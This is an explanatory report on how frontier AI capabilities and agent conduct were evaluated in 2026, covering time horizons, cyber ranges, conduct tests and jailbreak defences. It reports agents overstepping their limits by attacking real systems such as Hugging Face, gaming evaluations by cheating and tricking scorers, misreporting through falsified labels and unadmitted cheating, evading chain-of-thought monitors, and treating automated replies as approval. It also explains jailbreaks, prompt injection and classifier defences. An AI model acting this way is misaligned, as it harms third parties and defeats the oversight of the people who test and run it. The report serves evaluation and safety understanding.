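| Treating every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
| Using one slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and adjusting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, the model's horizon falls when METR credits it with more successes. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and under a logistic curve such failures are almost impossible for a strong model. Fitting them makes the curve flatter, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR removed these failures, the curve became steeper and reached 50% at a shorter task length.

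METR suspects that Opus 4.6's results on the public tasks reflect a real strength at optimisation problems, and Anthropic said it had not trained the model on those tasks. Even so, a handful of tasks changed the horizon estimate by almost five hours. All the alternative estimates in the table lie inside the confidence interval, so none of them rules out 12 hours. But the version with one slope for all models best predicted the results that METR had left out of the fit, which is some reason to prefer a lower figure.

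The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. METR originally found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For models released since 2024, it calculated a doubling time of 109 days with the old suite and 89 with the new one. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling times changed by less than 10%. When the analysis also counted people's failed attempts, the horizons themselves rose by 28–47%. This is an amateur analysis with mostly AI-written code, but the result makes sense because the growth rate stays the same if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. An error that grew with task length would distort the growth rate. Such an error might arise if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

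METR published a larger update on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

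This may be partly because developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A program can also check the answers to METR's older tasks, so these tasks may favour the kinds of work that models have trained on most.

Data from real work suggest the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November, estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. METR's original curve predicts that Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, would succeed on 43–53% of tasks of that length. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models differ, but one would expect OpenAI's newer agents to do better. Their success rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. They succeeded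 at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He seems right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can be trusted with every 12-hour job. METR itself lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate an eight-hour working day. But the success rate on OpenAI's longer tasks more than doubled in seven months, so progress on messy work may not be slow, even if it is slower than on benchmarks.

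### Cyber ranges

Testers often measure hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, where an agent has to exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. These are useful for testing individual skills, but a real intruder also has to combine them, for example by getting into one machine, finding a password there and using it to reach the next. Testers can measure this on a practice network called a cyber range. One of AISI's ranges is a simulated company network with 32 steps between the start and the attacker's goal.

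In early 2026 AISI tested seven models on two ranges it had built. In April it tested Claude Mythos Preview and found continued progress on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulations from start to finish. In May AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks models could complete on their own had been doubling every few months, and that the latest models had exceeded its earlier trends.

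In July AISI found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If a developer keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, it may therefore be only a few months before people can get a similar ability without those safeguards. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American models in a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI. AISI's later posts on cyber testing, up to late October, are mostly about what agents did without permission.

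A full attack on a range can use a great deal of computing power, so testers may run each model only a few times. Suppose one system completes the 32-step network in 3 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for the first system and 26% to 88% for the second. These intervals overlap heavily, so the second system may not be better, even though it succeeded twice as often.

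If the two systems were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes in these 20 runs at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time. With 40 runs each and the same success rates (24 successes to 12), a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. Ten runs are enough to show that a system can complete the attack at all, which may be what a developer most needs to know, but they are too few to rank two systems this close together.

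Testers can learn more from each run by counting completed steps, since an agent that reaches step 30 has done better than one that stops at step 4. But the steps aren't independent trials. If one step requires breaking an unusual kind of encryption, an agent that can't do it may get no further, even if it could have completed every later step.

A result on a range also depends on how realistic the network is. If nobody is watching for intruders, an agent that tries thousands of passwords may succeed, whereas a real company would have locked it out within minutes.

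### From a score to a threshold decision

A safety framework requires the developer to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and a test score alone is not enough to settle this. The developer must first judge whether its testers brought out the model's full ability. Their effort to do so is called elicitation. METR uses a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix problems that make the model fail for irrelevant reasons, such as a badly formatted command. It then runs the model on a separate, larger test set, because a scaffold adjusted on the test set might suit those tasks and few others. Afterwards, METR checks whether the agent cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish.

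Even good testers can miss abilities that appear after release, when thousands of people may try scaffolds the developer never thought of. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, acting at a score below the one it considers dangerous.

A developer might think the danger begins when an agent completes a range in half its runs. If outsiders have previously added about 15 percentage points with better scaffolds, and the developer expects another 10 points from improvements before its next round of tests, it would have to act once its own testers reach 25%. With only ten runs, it would also struggle to tell 25% from 50%, so it would need a larger margin or more runs. But a very large margin would put burdensome restrictions on models that aren't dangerous.

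The developer also has to decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. A single convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability. To show that the model lacks it, the developer needs a test that any dangerous model would pass, and the model has to fail that test after a serious effort to make it succeed. Many possible results meet neither standard. For example, a model may pass every test the developer has, but all of them may be easier than a real attack. The developer then can't prove that the model has the ability or justify saying that it doesn't.

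As the best models score close to the maximum on more tests, it becomes harder to tell from the results whether a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench on its first attempt and 99.2% within four, according to noze. Those scores gave almost no basis for ruling out that the model had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. They did not show that it had reached the threshold either, because SRE-Bench tests reverse-engineering a program, which is not the same as attacking a hardened system.

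Within four weeks, OpenAI nevertheless went from being unable to rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra to confirming them. It had better evidence than SRE-Bench from two sources. ExploitBench, an internal test, was built around recent vulnerabilities, which the model was less likely to have seen in training. In the expert-led assessments, Astra had defeated a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These assessments rightly tested the model without the released product's safeguards, which can hide an ability without removing it.

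Automated AI research is harder to judge, since no single demonstration would settle whether AI is speeding up a whole company. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a summary by METR (2026) of its tests. METR had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. It stressed that it was not checking whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold.

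Between 12 August and 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmarks since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Allowing for other uncertainties, METR put the plausible range at 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that number.

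The index shares the time horizon's weakness of measuring tasks that are easy to verify, and METR warns that it might exaggerate the real improvement. It is still better evidence than people's own estimates. In informal votes on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a person can work much faster without the company speeding up as much. For example, a researcher who writes code in a tenth of the time may still have to wait a week for a training run.

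Anthropic's policy is concerned about AI being able to compress two years of AI progress into one. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9, with an interval that includes 2, so the estimate doesn't establish whether AI has reached that level. METR also compared recent progress with 2024 and 2025, while the policy uses the pace of 2018 to 2024, and the ratio could be quite different against that earlier baseline.

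METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Cotra went further after reading her colleagues' work, writing that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed.

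Outsiders can't easily decide who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a company report on where Anthropic stands relative to its policy.

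That report will have to settle whether Anthropic must rule the ability out or someone must first show that the models have it. METR's review is enough reason to treat the July models as over the threshold in the first case, but not in the second.

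## How the conduct of AI agents is tested

Unlike a capability evaluation, which measures what an agent can do, a conduct test measures what the agent does when it has a choice. If an agent stays out of a server because it lacks the skill to break in, testers learn nothing about its conduct. A good conduct test therefore gives the agent a real opportunity to misbehave, and also an acceptable way to finish the task or give up.

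Developers test for four kinds of conduct, illustrated here with an agent that handles invoices. Harmful compliance means doing harm at a user's request, such as sending fake invoices for a fraudster. Resistance to prompt injection means ignoring hidden instructions, such as a line in a supplier's PDF that tells the agent to change the bank details. Staying within authorised scope means using only the systems and permissions the task allows. An agent allowed to pay bills of up to £500 shouldn't use a manager's log-in to pay a larger one. Honest completion means doing the work as intended and reporting it truthfully, so the agent shouldn't mark a bill as paid when the payment failed.

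An agent can do well on one kind of conduct test and badly on another. For example, training it to refuse to help fraudsters may not stop it from taking a forbidden shortcut on a legitimate task.

### Tests of compliance, prompt injection and honesty

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of all four. For harmful compliance, OpenAI gives the model conversations based on difficult cases from real use, some of which include connections to outside services. It judges the model's actions as well as its final answer, since an agent could send a threatening email and then write a polite refusal. OpenAI found Astra safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when users wanted help with fraud or planning a violent attack. Because OpenAI chose difficult cases, the failure rate doesn't show how often agents do harm in ordinary use. A model could also pass by refusing everything, so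 OpenAI separately checks how often its models refuse harmless requests.

OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, to test how well agents resist prompt injection. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks that tried to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. It estimated that at least one of 15 attempts in a given scenario would succeed 27.0% of the time against Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra.

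Astra also resisted 99.79% of OpenAI's own automated injection attacks, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would need about 18 attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once at the old rate, and about 330 at the new one. That is a large improvement, but someone who can post text on many web pages may well get 330 attempts. Gray Swan's less favourable result is probably the better guide, because OpenAI had trained Astra against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test.

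Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested honesty with a simulated research project in which the model had to label data. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. After some of its dishonest runs, Astra repeated its false claims to a person or withheld a correction. In a further 20,000 runs, the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified no labels. Apollo had only three days for all its tests, and did not consider the low rates substantial evidence about Astra's character, mainly because the model often mentioned that it might be in a test.

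### Tests of authorised scope

One of OpenAI's scope tests uses a honeypot, a tempting target that testers plant to see who attacks it. OpenAI took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking challenges, and put a second copy of each answer in a nearby service outside the task. Stealing this copy took real effort but was easier than solving the problem. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. Astra solved the assigned problem in 1.3% of runs and otherwise failed honestly.

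In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI described testing whether agents would carry out a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches people by tampering with software they rely on. The agent faced a difficult hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and had an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated everything the agent touched, so it couldn't harm anyone. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

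The table compares the two models on this test and on five of OpenAI's.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model has blocked the agent's action | Retrying the action or getting round the block | 5% | 0% |
| Software denies access or shows a warning | Looking for another way to do the same thing | 64% | 19% |
| Very hard hacking problem with a honeypot | Mounting a substantial attack on the honeypot | 55.4% | 0% |
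| Message board with improper instructions from other agents | Following the instructions | 52% | 0% |
| Office work with ambiguous instructions | Any unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| AISI's simulated hacking challenge | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Astra did better on all of OpenAI's tests and much worse on AISI's. Part of the reason may be that AISI's figure depends on ability as well as conduct. It counts completed attacks, and a weaker model might attempt one and fail. GPT-5.5, which is older than both models, completed none.

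OpenAI may also have mainly fixed the kinds of misconduct it already knew about. It wrote the honeypot test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and several other tests after Astra's training ended. It says it did not train Astra on honeypots, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The honeypot result suggests that those penalties improved Astra's conduct in a new setting, though AISI's result suggests that they did not do so in every setting.

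Astra often asked for permission before attacking. This is an improvement on the older models, neither of which ever asked, but it offers little protection if nobody reads the request. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Clearer instructions helped much more. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when AISI's instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. AISI's later figure of 29.2% is more than double the 12%, presumably because the set-up or counting method had changed.

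### How agents cheat

Cheating in an ability test can make an agent look more capable than it is. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

METR's estimate of the horizon was 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave an estimate of 71 hours, but left METR with no data for several of its longest tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, and the upper limit is about five and a half years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

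None of the three methods is clearly right. An agent that cheated might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting the attempt as a failure could understate its ability. But finding a bug in METR's tests is weak evidence that an agent could do the real job. METR instead relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

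In July, AISI found the same problem in models other than Sol. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, it defined cheating as using a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. An automated monitor read the agents' reasoning and actions in AISI's hacking tests. Every model it checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. AISI treats its rates as minimums because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

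More capable models did not cheat more often, so AISI suspects that the details of training matter more than ability. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they did not reliably admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. They also often did not mention the cheating in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

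AISI therefore checks transcripts by hand before it publishes ability scores. It knows of no cheating that has inflated these scores, though its staff and its monitor could both have missed some. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

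### When an agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, or worse because it concludes that nothing around it is real. A tester who sees only the result can't tell which has happened.

Apollo found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At its highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. These figures include only what the models wrote. In AISI's supply-chain test, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has worked out that the targets are fake, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

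OpenAI tries to avoid this problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Sol and Astra each finish it with simulated tools. Another model, asked to identify the original run in each pair, wrongly chose Astra's simulated version 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing.

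OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%). In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.6% of its runs, and Sol did so in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model had mentioned a possible test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so test recognition probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

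A bigger problem is that the monitor judges misconduct partly from the chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating reasoning there, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because misconduct was harder to detect.

METR was reassured that Sol's faults were so obvious, because a company that caught them would probably catch worse ones too. It wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. Astra came out a little over two months later with far fewer visible faults and less revealing reasoning. OpenAI's results don't show that Astra has learned to avoid detection, but they can't rule it out.

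### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In summer 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all discovered that agents in their hacking tests had attacked real systems.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure the full hacking ability of Sol and an unreleased research model. It switched off the products' safeguards and used a sandbox that was meant to have no internet access. Some agents reached the internet through a shared internal service on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

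Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They published their findings as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Agents most often joined to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, but rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity and the research model for most of the rest.

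Impossible tasks seem to have contributed a great deal to the incident. ExploitGym included 198 problems that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of its 898 problems but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and that they did this more often as training went on. The company had unintentionally trained the model in some of the conduct that later caused the incident.

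Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the ExploitGym agents, but they decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, they discovered that someone had taken control of the internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, a day before agents reached the internet again.

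OpenAI has since cut back network access for its research systems and extended monitoring to training and evaluation. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It estimates that the new monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its models must now pass conduct tests before employees can use them widely.

### Anthropic's three organisations

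OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The earliest cases dated from April. By the time the report was published, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

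Anthropic had intended the models to attack fictional companies in a simulation run by an outside partner. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the models had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Claude found real systems without having to escape from anything, and initially took them for part of the exercise.

Three models reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and continued each time after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and published one, which ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the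 target was real.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. That seems fair for the research model, which acted on false information and corrected itself. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had worked out the truth. Anthropic also accepts that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour. The company stopped its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it found the first signs of them, and promised to monitor test runs more closely and check its partners more strictly.

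### AISI's 122 runs

AISI ran seven models on two practice networks to compare the networks. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safety classifiers. Its *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

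Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. This makes the difference less informative than it looks.

The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI. They did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going outside the task. But AISI found the same conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed, so impossible tasks can't fully explain it.

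AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within an hour. It now requires a reason for giving agents internet access, is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that tasks have a legitimate solution. On 1 October AISI published an update on these security changes and the remaining work.

Anthropic's 6 in 141,006 runs and AISI's 10 in 122 are not comparable, because AISI's agents all had open internet access, whereas Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have obtained it. Most of the agents in Anthropic's count may never have had a route out. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

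### How conduct affected training and releases

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, along with models derived from it. In August it also paused some work on Astra. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

Anthropic also paused some training. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's own account, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), describes a narrower pause, which lasted several weeks and covered the riskier environments in which the company trains models by reinforcement learning.

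OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in a training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* instead attributes the decision to doubts about whether existing safeguards would be enough for future models. The two explanations are compatible, since an agent that is more likely to exceed its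 authorised scope needs stronger safeguards.

GPT-6 Astra had also overstepped in AISI's simulations, but OpenAI still released it, with a monitor on every external use that involves tools. Outsiders can't easily tell why one model passed and the other did not. The High and Critical thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern ability, so they don't define how much misconduct is acceptable. The conduct tests that OpenAI's models must now pass before wide internal use would be easier to judge if the company published the failure rates it accepts.

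### Does misconduct in a test make a product unsafe?

Most of the worst results in this section come from agents without the safeguards that customers' agents have. If a model attacks strangers' computers in such a test, that doesn't show the model is unsafe to use unless there is also evidence that the safeguards would not have prevented the attack.

Some of that evidence is favourable. In preliminary experiments after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI added the instructions and scaffold that Codex users get, and found that attacks on forbidden systems could fall to less than 1% of their previous rate. It also found that Codex's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Anthropic says its standard safeguards would have blocked what its models did. But both companies are judging their own products, and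 neither gives enough detail for outsiders to check their claims.

A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough. In the honeypot test, Sol attacked forbidden systems in 55.4% of runs. The safeguards would reduce that rate to about 0.55%, which would still mean six or seven attackers among 1,200 agents. Even a few attackers could matter, because at Hugging Face hundreds of agents copied a technique that one agent had discovered.

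Safeguards also reduce some kinds of misconduct much less than others. In OpenAI's office tests, giving agents the standard policy on when to ask for the user's approval reduced Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. A classifier built to recognise hacking may not flag an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong colleague.

A model can also do harm without being deployed to customers. The three incidents happened before release or in special test conditions, and the safeguards that the developers had planned for customers did not protect the affected organisations. For the people who run such tests, misconduct with safeguards off is direct evidence of danger, because they use the model in those conditions. The same test would be more relevant to a customer if someone other than the developer ran it with every safeguard on.

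## How jailbreak defences work

Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to see what the model can do, but customers use it with the safeguards on. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that bypasses these safeguards and gets the user help the developer meant to withhold.

### What counts as a jailbreak

People often use the word more loosely, which causes confusion because the looser uses call for different defences or for none.

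The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. A filter that checks users' requests for harmful intent may therefore do little against prompt injection, because the user's own request, such as asking an agent to summarise an inbox, is harmless. An attacker can also combine the two by hiding a jailbreak in a web page that somebody else's agent will read.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before a conversation starts, such as what tone to take with customers. Anthropic does not try to stop users from getting Claude to reveal these instructions, and it publishes its own system prompts. A leak doesn't help anyone attack a power station, though it might embarrass a company that had put something confidential in the prompt.

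Getting a model to give an answer that its developer allows is not a jailbreak. If someone gets a model to explain a well-known old software flaw, no safeguard has failed, even if the answer looks alarming. Requests that the developer blocks only as a precaution are harder to classify. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) classes a technique that gets around such a block as a minor jailbreak, because it defeats a safeguard but unlocks nothing very dangerous. Anthropic took this view of the technique that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in June.

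Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of forbidden requests in a field. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that this is because a novice who wants to make a chemical weapon needs detailed, correct answers to many questions and can't tell which answers are wrong. In their simplified model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise the chance at every step. They offer the model only as an illustration, since real steps aren't independent or equally hard.

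### Four layers of defence

Developers start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. They show it examples of good answers and refusals, then reward it for responses that people or other AI systems prefer. This training can cover any subject, including those without a classifier. It can also teach the model to answer only part of a request, such as by explaining to an administrator how ransomware spreads but declining to write any.

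The weakness of refusal training is that the model keeps the ability it has learned not to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) warns that a model may comply with a forbidden request once someone rewords it, and that retraining on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals altogether. Sharma and colleagues measured how much protection it gives against determined users, with a sample of prompts from people they had paid to attack their system. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time against a model with no refusal training and 14% against a model with it. Adding a classifier on the model's inputs cut this to 2%, and a further classifier on its outputs cut it to 0.5%. (Even the unprotected model's rate was low, probably because the attackers had altered their questions so much to get past the safeguards.)

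Safety classifiers catch many of these attacks because they are separate from the model. A prompt that gets the model to comply still has to get past a system built for a different purpose. Engineers can also retrain a classifier when they learn of a new jailbreak, without changing the model. But a classifier works from text, which may not show who is asking.

Access rules can give two people different answers to the same question, depending on whether they have been vetted. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model as two products, according to The Hacker News (2026). The public got Claude Fable 5, which sent flagged requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A vetted group of cyber defenders and infrastructure operators got Claude Mythos 5, without the cyber safeguards. Access rules don't help if a vetted employee turns to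 crime or someone steals their log-in.

Monitoring conversations after the model has answered can catch misuse that no single message reveals, though too late to stop those answers. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a user who, within an hour, asks many increasingly specific questions about how to exploit a flaw, none of which triggers a filter. Analysts can also search stored conversations for a jailbreak they have just learned about.

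### Written rules and synthetic examples

Sharma and colleagues' Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic published in early 2025, are the best-documented example of the classifier layer. The method starts with a constitution, separate from Claude's Constitution, that lists in ordinary language what users may and may not get. The version for chemical weapons allows high-school chemistry, lists of common medicines and the properties of household chemicals. It restricts help with acquiring or purifying dangerous chemicals, or making them in larger quantities.

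The team then needs thousands of training examples, but few real users ask for help with chemical weapons. So it has a model without refusal training write requests and answers for every harmful and harmless category. Software removes accidental refusals and produces variants of each example, for instance by translating or paraphrasing it. Another model writes new attacks based on known jailbreaks, and contractors supply ordinary harmless conversations. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the rules and generate new examples.

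The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones, because a classifier trained only on descriptions of chemical weapons as forbidden might flag all chemistry.

Developers use the examples to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token k it estimates the probability p_k that the complete answer will be harmful. If p_k rises above a set threshold, the system stops the answer.

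Suppose the threshold is 0.5. An answer about cleaning products might score 0.01, then 0.02, then 0.04, and reach the user in full. Another might begin in the same way but jump to 0.7 when it turns to purifying a restricted chemical, and the user would see only the harmless beginning. Once the system has stopped an answer, a lower score on some later token can't restart it. What matters in use is therefore the highest score so far, and the training gradually takes this into account by using the following score:

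score after k tokens = (1 − ω) × p_k + ω × max(p_1, …, p_k)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Sharma and colleagues did not use the maximum from the start because the classifier would then learn from only one token in each answer, which can make training unstable.

The first prototype resisted attackers well but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A later version, built to block chemical weapons requests, used a much longer list of harmless topics, adjusted thresholds and a smaller underlying model. The system refused more than 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts with these classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%.

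The 0.38% figure represents only about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so it is less precise than it looks. It also depends on what the rules cover. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, which also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### Why one filter is not enough

When attackers are rare, false positives are as much of a problem for blocking requests as for banning accounts. Suppose a service receives one million requests, ten of which are malicious. Its classifier catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 1,000 requests. If the service blocks every flagged request, only about one in a hundred of the 1,010 it blocks is malicious.

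Raising the threshold would make the classifier miss some of the ten. A larger, more accurate classifier would be expensive to run on a million requests.

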